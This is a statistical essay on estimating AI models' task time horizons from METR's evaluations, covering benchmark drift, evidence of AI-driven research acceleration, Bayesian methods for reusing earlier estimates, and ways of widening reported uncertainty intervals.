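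nostalgebraist also offers a competing explanation. OpenAI's scores went through a similar doubling of slope in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. That would be real progress on the benchmarks, but it would say much less about AI speeding up research. METR itself concedes, according to Infobae, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline raises the ratio without any drift in the measurement.

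METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration. This rules out one real cause but doesn't test for drift. If anything, removing a competing explanation makes drift slightly more likely.

Evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks should be more useful, since its biases have other causes. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, with good reason. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in that survey as a "no".

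Records of code are less subjective. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers' effective output has more than doubled, if each line is as good as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers by four to nine times to double the rate of progress, and perhaps by ten times to sustain the doubled rate as easy improvements run out. Kwa's figure is therefore consistent with METR's estimate but doesn't establish it. The figure of 12 would fit well, but it comes from the weak polls.

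Revenue growth doesn't clearly confirm an acceleration either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. He explains the apparent acceleration by noting that Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, has become a larger part of the total. Anthropic's steady growth rate isn't a sign of faster progress there, although sales depend on much besides capability.

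METR saw internal data on training efficiency and on the strength of models at different stages of training, which may avoid some of the biases of public benchmarks. In the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. If that indicator depends on the same benchmarks as the AECI, its agreement with the AECI adds little evidence.

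Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably accelerated, because no single form of drift comes close to 14 points a year and the ordinary Epoch index also shows it. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Several of the possible biases would lower the ratio, and a true value of 1.5 would not be surprising after allowing for them. The published evidence doesn't support any particular figure for research that needs judgement.

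Anthropic could narrow down the possible causes with a crossed comparison. It still has its older models, so it could test them alongside the new ones on fresh, private tasks, with the same scaffold and budget. If the slope still changed in late 2025, leaked tasks and changes of procedure couldn't be the reason. To test the effect of easy grading as well, Anthropic would have to include some tasks that only people can judge.

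## Using an earlier estimate as a prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the new data arrive. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how probable each possible value makes the data, and rescales the product to get an updated distribution, the posterior. The posterior from one run can then serve as the prior for the next. For two estimates of the same model's log horizon with normally distributed errors, this gives a weighted average:

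combined estimate = (y₁/s₁² + y₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here y₁ and s₁ are the old estimate and its standard error, and y₂ and s₂ are the new ones. The combined standard error, 1/√(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²), is smaller than both s₁ and s₂. The Kalman filter combines estimates in the same way, but with an explicit term for bias. Without that term, the combined estimate can be wrong and its interval too narrow.

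### Old bias and double counting

Any bias in the old estimate passes into the combined one. METR's log of updates shows that METR posted its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March. The correction lowered the estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12 hours, a difference of 0.28 doublings. An evaluator who used the February figure as a prior for a later, equally precise run would have carried half of that error into the combined estimate, even though METR had already fixed it. Further runs would dilute the error, but the uncertainty interval would narrow without accounting for it.

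Carrying an estimate forward also counts shared tasks twice, because the formula treats the errors in the two results as independent even though the shared tasks give them some of the same random error. The problem grows with each update. Suppose an evaluator combines five runs, each with a standard error of half a doubling and a correlation of 0.7 between any two runs' errors. The formula gives a standard error of 0.22 doublings, but the correct value is 0.44, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 69% of the time, even with no bias.

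### Refitting the raw data

Double counting happens when an evaluator carries forward only the horizon from an earlier estimate. If the evaluator carried forward the posterior for everything in the statistical model, including the difficulty of each task, updating run by run would give the same answer as analysing all the data at once. An evaluator who already knows that a particular task is unusually easy for an AI model learns little about its horizon from another success on that task. The published horizon contains no information about individual tasks, so an evaluator who has only that number would treat the same success as new evidence.

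Refitting all the attempts together in a joint item response model solves this. Jonas Moss did so in an appendix to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, merging the two suites with the public data behind METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). His conclusions about the trend hardly changed, although the older models added a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. The raw data also show which task lengths METR measured and which it estimated. A commenter who works with METR recommended treating the two groups separately because the estimated lengths are noisier.

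A joint fit doesn't remove bias that all the runs share. Moss treated the human times as exact, and he warns that this makes his intervals too narrow.

With only published summaries, an evaluator has to estimate r, the correlation between the two runs' sampling errors, from the overlap between the suites. The best combination then gives the old result a weight of

(s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

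and has a variance of

s₁²·s₂²·(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the old estimate is 3.09 doublings (8.5 minutes) with a standard error of 0.51, and the new one is 1.85 (3.6 minutes) with a standard error of 0.57. The combined standard error is 0.38 if r, the correlation between the two estimates' errors, is 0. It rises to 0.49 if r is 0.7, which is hardly better than using the old estimate alone. Above an r of about 0.89, the formula gives the new estimate a negative weight, so a small mistake in r can make the combined estimate much less accurate.

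When the suites overlap heavily, using the newer result alone is usually better. METR's new suite keeps most of the old tasks, so the new result already contains most of the information in the old one. An old result adds much more information when it comes from different tasks.

### Three ways to discount old evidence

Even a biased old result can be useful. Suppose two independent results are equally precise and only the old one is biased. Their plain average has a smaller typical total error than the new result alone if the bias is less than 1.4 times the standard error of each result. With a standard error of half a doubling, the bias can be up to 0.7 doublings. The evaluator doesn't know the bias, though, so a compromise between fully pooling the results and discarding the old one is attractive.

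Medical statisticians have developed several such compromises, mainly so that new clinical trials can use data from patients in earlier ones. The best known is the power prior, from Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ; old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

L is the likelihood of the old data, π₀ is the analyst's prior before seeing any data, and a₀ is a number between 0 and 1. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, an article that applies the method to two cancer trials, explains that a₀ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update and a₀ = 0 ignores the old data. Values above 1 generally make no sense because they would give old data more weight than current data. For a normally distributed estimate and a flat π₀, the power prior is a normal distribution with mean y₁ and variance s₁²/a₀. An a₀ of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as halving the number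 of independent task families in the old run.

The analyst can fix a₀ by judgement or derive it from the expected drift. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, connected the power prior to models in which each study has its own true value, and used the connection to produce a guide value for a₀. With normal errors and a flat π₀, the guide value is

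a₀ = s₁² / (s₁² + δ²)

where δ is the standard deviation of the drift between the two runs. METR's seven repeated models suggest a δ of about 0.49 doublings if r is 0.7, which gives an a₀ of 0.52 for GPT-4. If the old run had been twice as precise, a₀ would fall to 0.21. That may look perverse, but extra precision in the old run does nothing to reduce the drift. An evaluator who kept a₀ at 0.5 for every old run would trust the largest ones far too much.

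Another option is to give a₀ its own prior, usually a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1), and update it with the data. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) shows that in the original version of this approach, the result depends on constants in the likelihood that should be irrelevant. Suppose a model passes three of six attempts at a task. The probability of three passes in any order is 20 times the probability of the particular order that occurred. Either can serve as the likelihood, since both contain the same information about the model, but using the first introduces a factor of 20^a₀, which favours larger values of a₀. The normalized power prior removes this factor by rescaling the prior to a total probability of 1 for every a₀.

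The commensurate prior, which *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* credits to Hobbs and colleagues, gives the two runs separate true values, θ₁ and θ₂, and assumes that the new one lies near the old one:

θ₂ ~ N(θ₁, δ²)

With a flat initial prior on θ₁, the prior for θ₂ has mean y₁ and variance s₁² + δ². Statisticians often write δ² as 1/τ. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that a larger τ means more borrowing from the old data. The analyst usually gives τ a prior and updates it based on how well the data sets agree. If δ is known, the commensurate prior is identical to a power prior with the guide value above. The commensurate prior suits bias better than a fixed a₀ does because δ² stays in the variance however large the old run was.

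The robust mixture allows for the possibility that the old result is irrelevant:

prior(θ) = w × N(y₁, s₁²) + (1 − w) × N(m, V)

The first component is the old estimate, and the second is a vague distribution with a large variance V. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* attributes this approach to Schmidli and colleagues and interprets the starting weight on the vague component as the probability that the old and new data conflict. In their version, the informative component summarises several earlier trials and already includes the variation between them. Bayes' rule then updates w according to how well each component predicted the new result.

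*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of such methods, describes a practical use of the mixture proposed by Schmidli and colleagues. Partway through a trial, researchers check whether outcomes for the old and new control patients agree, and recruit fewer new control patients if they do. Evaluators could similarly rerun a few repeated models first and use the results to decide how many more to rerun.

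All three methods come from clinical trials, where the new study defines the target. A trial's organisers want to know how current patients respond, so they discount the old data and leave the new data at full weight. In AI evaluation, the new run may be more biased than the old one, in which case discounting the old result pulls the estimate towards the new run's error. These methods estimate the new procedure's average result, so an evaluator who wants to estimate true capability still has to add the uncertainty about the new run's bias.

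### The mixture applied to GPT-4

For GPT-4 (November 2023), both components start with a weight of 0.5. The vague component is centred on the old estimate with a standard deviation of 3 doublings, so an eightfold error would be unsurprising under it. The calculation treats the two sampling errors as independent.

1. Find how well the informative component predicted the new result. Its prediction has a mean of 3.09 and a variance of 0.51² + 0.57², or 0.585. The probability density at 1.85 is 0.140.
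2. Do the same for the vague component. Its prediction has a variance of 3² + 0.57², or 9.32, and a density of 0.120 at 1.85.
3. Update the weight. The informative component now has 0.140/(0.140 + 0.120), or 0.54.
4. Combine the new result with each component separately. This gives 2.54 doublings for the informative component and 1.89 for the vague one.
5. Average the two with the updated weights. The result is 2.24 doublings, or 4.7 minutes.

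| Method | Estimate in minutes | Standard error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| New result alone | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Robust mixture | 4.7 | 0.57 |
| Power prior, a₀ = 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| Commensurate prior, δ = 0.49 | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| Full pooling | 5.8 | 0.38 |

The mixture moves the estimate 0.39 doublings towards the old result but does not make it more precise. Its 95% interval is 2.0 to 9.3 minutes, which is as wide in doublings as the interval for the new result alone.

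Surprisingly, the weight on the old result rises even though the new result lies outside the old interval. The informative component predicted the new result rather poorly, but the vague component did slightly worse because it spread its probability so thinly. Widening the vague component therefore increases the weight on the old result. With a standard deviation of 10 doublings, the weight rises to 0.78 and the estimate to 5.2 minutes. With a standard deviation of 30, the weight is 0.91. An evaluator who picks a very large variance to be cautious therefore gets nearly full pooling. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, a simulation study for a bone cancer trial, likewise found that a design's performance depended on the variance of the vague component as well as on the weights.

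### Checking for conflict

The simplest check compares the new result with what the prior predicted. For a power prior, this is

z = (y₂ − y₁) / √(s₂² + s₁²/a₀)

With a₀ = 1, this is the earlier test for independent runs, which gave −1.6 for GPT-4. With a₀ = 0.5, z is −1.35, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the discounted prior is reasonably consistent with the new result. If z is still beyond ±2 after discounting, the discount was probably too small, and the evaluator should look for the cause of the gap before combining the estimates.

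A second check is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two densities in the mixture. Here it is 0.140/0.120, or about 1.2 in favour of the old result, which is practically no evidence either way. The two checks can disagree because z measures how badly the prior predicted the result, while the Bayes factor measures whether the prior predicted it worse than a particular alternative did.

Shared tasks weaken both checks. With a correlation of r = 0.7, the same gap gives a z of −2.9. If the informative component allows for this correlation, its weight in the mixture falls to about 0.09 and the estimate falls to 3.9 minutes. Double counting these tasks therefore narrows the interval and hides the conflict that should have prevented the pooling.

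### The limits of automatic discounting

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that two results can provide little information for choosing the discount. They used two trials of the same pair of drugs, with log risk ratios of 0.16 and 0.15 and standard errors of 0.06. The posterior for a₀ hardly differed from the uniform prior they started with, even though the two results were almost identical.

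More patients wouldn't have helped. Pawel and colleagues proved that if a₀ has a Beta(p, q) prior and the two estimates agree exactly, its posterior gets no further than Beta(p + ½, q), even with unlimited new data. With a uniform prior, the mean of a₀ rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. The method therefore never fully pools the old data with the new, though it can discount the old data completely if the conflict is large enough. It also discounts slowly as the conflict grows. Even when the new estimate has no error and lies three of the old estimate's standard errors away from it, the posterior for a₀ has only a slight peak, at about 0.1.

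The table shows what both automatic methods give for a pair of results with GPT-4's standard errors, as the gap between the two results varies. The starting value is 0.5 in each case.

| Gap in doublings | z if independent | Mixture weight on the old result | Average a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1.24 (GPT-4) | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

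The mixture responds much more strongly to large conflicts, so it protects better against an old result that is badly wrong. Neither method adjusts much for a gap of about one doubling, which is the size of drift evaluators are most likely to face. For GPT-4, a starting weight of 0.1 on the old result gives an estimate of 3.9 minutes and a starting weight of 0.9 gives 5.6 minutes, so the evaluator's choice of weight affects the estimate far more than the data do.

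Pawel and colleagues say this is difficult because a₀ plays the same role as the variance between studies, which can't be estimated precisely from two studies. More attempts per run don't help, because there are still only two runs. An evaluator with two results should therefore choose the discount before seeing the newer result, based on drift in other models or past revisions, and publish the estimate under several discounts. METR's seven repeated models provide seven observed shifts, which is still few but much better than one. Automatic discounting becomes worthwhile when there are many old runs or many anchors.

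Borrowing also has a drawback when the result triggers a decision. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* considers a trial in children that borrows from one in adults. The treatment counts as successful if more than 20% of patients respond, and 30% of the adults did. Borrowing then makes the trial more likely to declare success, whether or not the treatment works well enough in children. The paper's general result is that borrowing typically can't increase power when false positives are strictly controlled. In the same way, a high old estimate makes an evaluator more likely to conclude that a model has crossed a danger threshold, whether or not it has. Some evaluators may accept the extra false alarms, but a low old estimate makes a real crossing easier to miss.

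### A model that nobody has measured

A new model has no earlier estimate of its own. The obvious prior is its predecessor's horizon plus the growth expected since then. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, so the prior for Opus 4.6 depends on the trend:

| Doubling time | Growth in 73 days, in doublings | Predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 |
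|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 0.37 | 6.3 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 0.56 | 7.2 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 0.82 | 8.6 hours |

METR measured 12 hours, above all three. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR employee's similar experience. Their January 2026 forecasts for software engineering, made when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, seemed much too conservative a month later.

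This prior should be wide. The standard error of Opus 4.5's estimate is about half a doubling. If individual models typically differ from the trend by another half a doubling, the middle prediction has a 95% interval of 2.7 to 19 hours, so 12 hours would not be surprising. METR also tested both models on the same tasks, so combining this prior with the new measurement counts those tasks twice.

Scores on other benchmarks avoid most of that overlap, but they need converting to METR's scale. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours on its own tasks, three times METR's figure. For GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the WeirdML horizons are on average 2.35 doublings above METR's corrected ones. Lowering 37.7 hours by 2.35 doublings predicts 7.4 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's scale. This is about as good a prior as the trend, whereas the unconverted 37.7 hours would have been a terrible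 one.

### The predictions of February 2026

In February 2026, a forecaster made a more elaborate attempt, before METR had published a horizon for Opus 4.6 or for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the item response model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and refitted it on ten tests of agentic work or difficult reasoning. They then fitted a line relating the resulting capability scores to the logarithms of METR's horizons for eight recent models, giving more weight to the more capable ones.

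The two new models had few available scores and only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher on it, with 65% against 63%. But Opus 4.6 had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles estimated to be the hardest benchmark, and this raised its predicted horizon far above GPT-5.3-Codex's. The forecaster distrusted the gap because companies tend to publish scores that make their models look good, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

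Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. In the new fit, GPT-5.3-Codex ranked slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had any new results.

| Source | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours |
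| Forecaster's guess before the refit | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours |
| Predecessor plus the 131-day trend | 7.2 hours | 7.9 hours |
| METR, first published | About 14.5 hours | About 6.5 hours |
| METR, corrected | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) | 5.8 hours (3.2 to 14.3) |

The first figure for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*. The corrected figures are in Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026). The trend prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex starts from GPT-5.2.

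The forecaster's guesses were 0.46 doublings below METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 and 0.50 doublings above the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both guesses fall well inside METR's intervals, but the forecaster missed the difference between the models. METR found Opus 4.6's horizon to be twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's, while the guesses were nearly equal and the refit wrongly ranked GPT-5.3-Codex higher. The first fit had the right order, but that order depended on a single puzzle benchmark, and adding one more model reversed it.

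The forecaster had fitted the line to uncorrected horizons, so the predictions also included METR's curve-fitting mistake. It is therefore fairer to compare them with METR's first figures, which gives errors of −0.74 and +0.34 doublings. With either set of figures, predicting from the benchmarks was about as accurate as predicting from the predecessor plus a trend, and two models are far too few to show which method is better.

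Donahue repeated the exercise in April 2026 with more data, to predict the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For 14 models released since o1, the benchmark scores explained 97.7% of the variation in log horizons, and predictions for models left out of the fit were typically off by about 9%, but most of those predictions were interpolated between other models in the data. For Opus 4.6, the newest and strongest model in the data, the fitted line gives about 9 hours, a quarter below METR's figure, even though the fit included that model.

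Donahue's main prediction for Mythos was 16 hours. When he fitted six different curves to all 19 models with METR horizons, the predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours, or 1.8 doublings. The prediction also depends on the source of the benchmark scores. Donahue found that capability scores based on companies' own results differ from those based on third-party results by 6 to 11 points, and Mythos is only about ten points ahead of Opus 4.6. METR's later measurement doesn't show whether 16 hours was right, because METR added Mythos on 8 May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

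### How much weight such a prior deserves

Going by these errors, a prior based on other benchmarks should have a standard deviation of at least half a doubling. That would make it about as informative as METR's measurement for older models, but it could outweigh METR's measurement for the strongest ones. Opus 4.6's corrected interval implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings, so a prior of 8.7 hours with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings would have 77% of the weight and lower the estimate from 12 hours to a little over nine. This is a rough figure because the interval is far from symmetric.

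That lower estimate is quite plausible. METR's correction for noise in the human times lowered the horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 5 hours 20 minutes when the same correction is applied to private tasks only. The outside predictions are closer to METR's noise-corrected estimate on the full suite than the official figure is. They aren't decisive, because the forecaster's and the trend's predictions for GPT-5.3-Codex were both too high.

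METR has used outside evidence informally in the same way. Its announcement of Opus 4.5's time horizon, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave an interval that extended past 20 hours. METR said it would be surprised by a horizon that long, given the model's other benchmark scores and METR's experience using the model. This was sensible because the suite had too few long tasks to set an upper bound on the horizon. A formal prior would have shown readers how much METR was discounting the upper end of the interval.

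Evaluators should still publish the estimate based on the measurement alone. If the prior comes from a trend, each combined estimate is closer to that trend than the measurement was, and a trend fitted to the combined estimates will look steadier than the data justify. Similarly, if the prior comes from other benchmarks, the combined estimate of a model's horizon can't be used to test how well those benchmarks predict horizons.

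## Setting the interval to report

METR's bootstrap interval covers uncertainty from the sampling of tasks and attempts. Link error covers uncertainty in the conversion between runs, and a filter covers any drift whose variance the evaluator can estimate. None of these covers undiscovered faults or a bias that every run shares. The evaluator therefore has to widen the interval further, using either the disagreement between results or an explicit judgement about each source of bias. Only the judgement can cover a shared bias.

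### The Birge ratio and the scale factor

In 1932, the physicist Raymond Birge compared the actual scatter of a set of measurements with the scatter their stated errors imply. For N results yᵢ with standard errors sᵢ, weights wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and weighted average ȳ:

χ² = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Birge ratio = √(χ² / (N − 1))

If the errors are independent and correctly stated, χ² averages N − 1 and the ratio is about 1. A ratio of 2 means that the results scatter twice as much as expected from their stated errors.

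The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, calls the same ratio the scale factor, S, and gives rules for using it in the *Review of Particle Physics* (Zyla and colleagues, 2020). If S is 1 or less and the data have no known problems, the Group accepts the ordinary error of the average. If S is somewhat above 1, it multiplies that error by S. If S is very large, it may publish no average, or replace the calculated error with an educated guess. The Group multiplies the error by S because at least one experiment has probably understated its own error. Since nobody knows which, the Group assumes that all of them did so by the same factor.

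For example, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has two results, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes. If their errors are independent, the weighted average is 5.8 minutes with a standard error of 0.38 doublings, and S is 1.6. Scaling the standard error by S raises it to 0.62 doublings, which widens the 95% interval from 3.5–9.7 minutes to 2.5–13 minutes. The new standard error is about half the gap between the two results, which is the case whenever two conflicting results have similar stated errors.

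With so few results, S depends mostly on chance. Two unbiased runs with correctly stated errors give an S above 1 about 32% of the time, so the evaluator often widens the interval unnecessarily. If the true errors are twice the stated ones, S still falls below 1 in 38% of cases, and the evaluator doesn't widen the interval. A bias that shifts every result by the same amount doesn't change S.

### Why the scale factor fails for o3

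METR's comparison of two suites and two platforms produced estimates of 94, 78, 116 and 119 minutes for o3. Their intervals imply standard errors of 0.46, 0.50, 0.36 and 0.37 doublings. The weighted average is 105 minutes, χ² is 1.26, and S is √(1.26/3), or 0.65. Because S is below 1, the interval needs no widening under the Particle Data Group's rules. It would run from 79 to 138 minutes, much narrower than any of the four original intervals.

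That precision is false because the four runs share most of their tasks. If the errors of every pair of runs have correlation r, the variance of the results around their average is only (1 − r) times the stated variance, so the expected scale factor is about √(1 − r), or 0.55 when r is 0.7. The observed 0.65 is slightly higher than that, and the corrected factor is 0.65/0.55, or about 1.2. The correlation also raises the standard error of the average from 0.21 to 0.36 doublings, which gives an interval of 64 to 171 minutes before any scaling.

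A low S doesn't prove that the runs share error, since four independent runs would give an S of 0.65 or less about a quarter of the time. Here, though, we know from the design that the runs share tasks. We also know that the bias drifted, because the crossed comparison put the new suite's effect on o3 at 0.46 doublings, about as large as the sampling error of a single run. S didn't reveal this drift because the stated errors include the variation expected from drawing new tasks for each run, but most of the tasks were reused.

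The Particle Data Group mostly avoids this problem by excluding results that aren't independent of others or that later results have superseded, so it would probably not average o3's four estimates. The *Review of Particle Physics* (Navas and colleagues, 2024) usually leaves correlations out of its averages and relies on this selection to reduce them. An evaluator who uses the same formula without selecting results this way will get intervals that are too narrow.

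### Random-effects variance

The scale factor multiplies every error by the same number. A random-effects analysis, the standard approach when medical researchers combine trials, instead adds the same variance to every result. In the notation used for drifting bias, each run has its own bias with standard deviation σ. A common estimate, from DerSimonian and Laird (1986), is:

σ² = (χ² − (N − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

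or zero if that is negative. The evaluator then averages the results again with weights of 1/(sᵢ² + σ²).

The two methods differ most when one run is much more precise than the others. Suppose a large run gives an estimate of 128 minutes for a model, with a standard error of 0.1 doublings, and two small runs give 194 and 223 minutes, each with a standard error of 0.4 doublings.

| Data | No widening | Scale factor | Random effects |
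|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two suites | 5.8 minutes, error 0.38 | 5.8 minutes, error 0.62 | 5.6 minutes, error 0.62 |
| o3, four runs | 105 minutes, error 0.21 | 105 minutes, error 0.21 | 105 minutes, error 0.21 |
| Invented example | 135 minutes, error 0.09 | 135 minutes, error 0.16 | 164 minutes, error 0.28 |

Scaling the sampling errors leaves the estimate close to the large run's result. A random-effects model moves it towards the small runs' results, because a bias of about 0.4 doublings would make all three runs nearly equally unreliable. The random-effects model is usually better for benchmarks, since a larger suite doesn't reduce the bias from a scaffold or a scoring rule. Scaling makes more sense if evaluators have miscalculated their sampling errors, for example by ignoring the similarity of tasks within a family.

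Random effects fails for o3 just as the scale factor does, because χ² is below 3 and the estimated σ is therefore zero. It also needs more runs than evaluators usually have. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment, a common remedy, allows for the uncertainty in σ by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18 for four runs and 12.7 for two. Most intervals from two runs are then too wide to be useful.

Neither method should treat a shared error as if it were separate for each run. When several experiments have the same systematic error, the Particle Data Group averages them using only their separate errors, then adds the shared error once. Even if o3's sampling errors were independent, a shared error of 0.5 doublings would raise the total error from 0.21 to 0.54 doublings. Adding the shared error to each run before averaging would give 0.33, which is too low because averaging doesn't reduce an error that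 every run shares.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are practically impossible. If scoring bugs or leaked tasks occasionally cause them, Student's t distribution describes the errors better. It resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, which get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. An error of more than five standard errors has a probability of about one in 1.7 million under a normal distribution, but about one in 130 under a t distribution with ν = 4. With ν = 4, the standard error is multiplied by 2.78 instead of 1.96 to get a 95% interval.

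With t-distributed errors, the evaluator multiplies each result's usual weight by:

(ν + 1) / (ν + zᵢ²)

where zᵢ is the result's distance from the combined estimate in standard errors. With ν = 4, a result five standard errors away gets about a seventh of the weight of an equally precise result at the centre. One bad run therefore does little damage.

A heavy-tailed analysis assumes that the outlier is the mistake. The *Review of Particle Physics* warns that sometimes the main body of data is wrong and the outlier is right. Taylor's review of the fundamental constants found this to be "not infrequent". The danger is greater with benchmarks, because runs that share tasks also share faults. If three runs contain a broken group of tasks and a fourth uses the repaired versions, the analysis will discount the repaired run. A handful of runs is also too few to estimate how heavy the tails are,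 so the evaluator has to choose ν by judgement.

### A judged allowance for each source

The most direct method is to list the sources of bias and give each one a correction cⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, in doublings:

corrected estimate = y + Σcⱼ

total variance = s² + L² + Σσⱼ²

Here s is the sampling error and L is the link error. The formula assumes that the sources are independent and that the list is complete. This method is the only one of these that can cover a bias shared by all runs, and it doesn't need several runs.

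The results depend heavily on how the evaluator interprets a range set by judgment. METR's range for the effect of noise in the human times, −1.3 to 0 doublings, implies a standard deviation of 0.34 if it is a 95% range and 0.51 if it is an 80% range. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, so evaluators should treat a range as 80% unless the person giving it has a record of accurate ranges.

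When two sources of bias overlap, correcting for each separately subtracts the shared part twice. An evaluator would make this error by applying both corrections from the METR note on modelling assumptions, one for the shape of the success curve and one for noise in task times, because they remove much of the same bias.

The assumption that the list of biases is complete is harder to defend. Before March 2026, an evaluator listing METR's sources of bias would probably not have included a penalty on steep curves, yet that penalty had raised some recent horizon estimates by up to 0.32 doublings. The list should therefore include an allowance for undiscovered faults, based on the size of past revisions.

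### The record of stated uncertainties

In other fields, stated errors have usually proved too small when checked against better information that came later. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values with the values that physicists later accepted. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties lay outside their 98% intervals, where 2% should have. In seven smaller sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If the errors were normally distributed, the actual errors were about 1.3 times as large as stated for the particle properties and 1.6 times as large for the median smaller set.

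David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) is a much broader study, covering 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. For pairs of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by its stated uncertainty. Disagreements of more than five standard errors were up to 100,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts. The differences followed heavy-tailed t distributions, some close to ν = 1, for which a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 12.7. Bailey compared measurements only with each other, so he can't detect an error that they all shared.

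Election polls can be checked against known outcomes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level contests between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied. If the standard error is half the right size, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only 67% of the time. Polls of the same election also shared an average bias of about two points, which averaging more polls wouldn't remove.

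### How much of this applies to benchmarks

The basic cause is the same. Stated errors, including those from METR's bootstrap, cover only the part of the procedure that someone knows how to calculate. Evaluators also never learn a model's true horizon, so they can remain overconfident for longer without noticing.

But the polling factor of two isn't a good correction for time horizons, because how much a calculated error understates the real one depends on its size relative to the bias. The Particle Data Group describes its problem as less severe than that of the fundamental constants because statistical errors in its data are often at least as large as systematic ones. Henrion and Fischhoff's figures fit that explanation, since the particle properties did better than most of the other sets.

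METR's calculated errors are large. With a sampling error of 0.5 doublings and an uncaptured bias of 0.5, the true error is 1.4 times the stated one. If METR added enough tasks to halve the sampling error, the true error would be 2.2 times the stated one, even though the estimate had improved. A fixed multiplier would widen the interval too much now and too little later, so it is better to add an allowance in doublings.

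Critics have also complained that METR's intervals are too wide. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet is obviously more capable. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the width comes largely from uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant.

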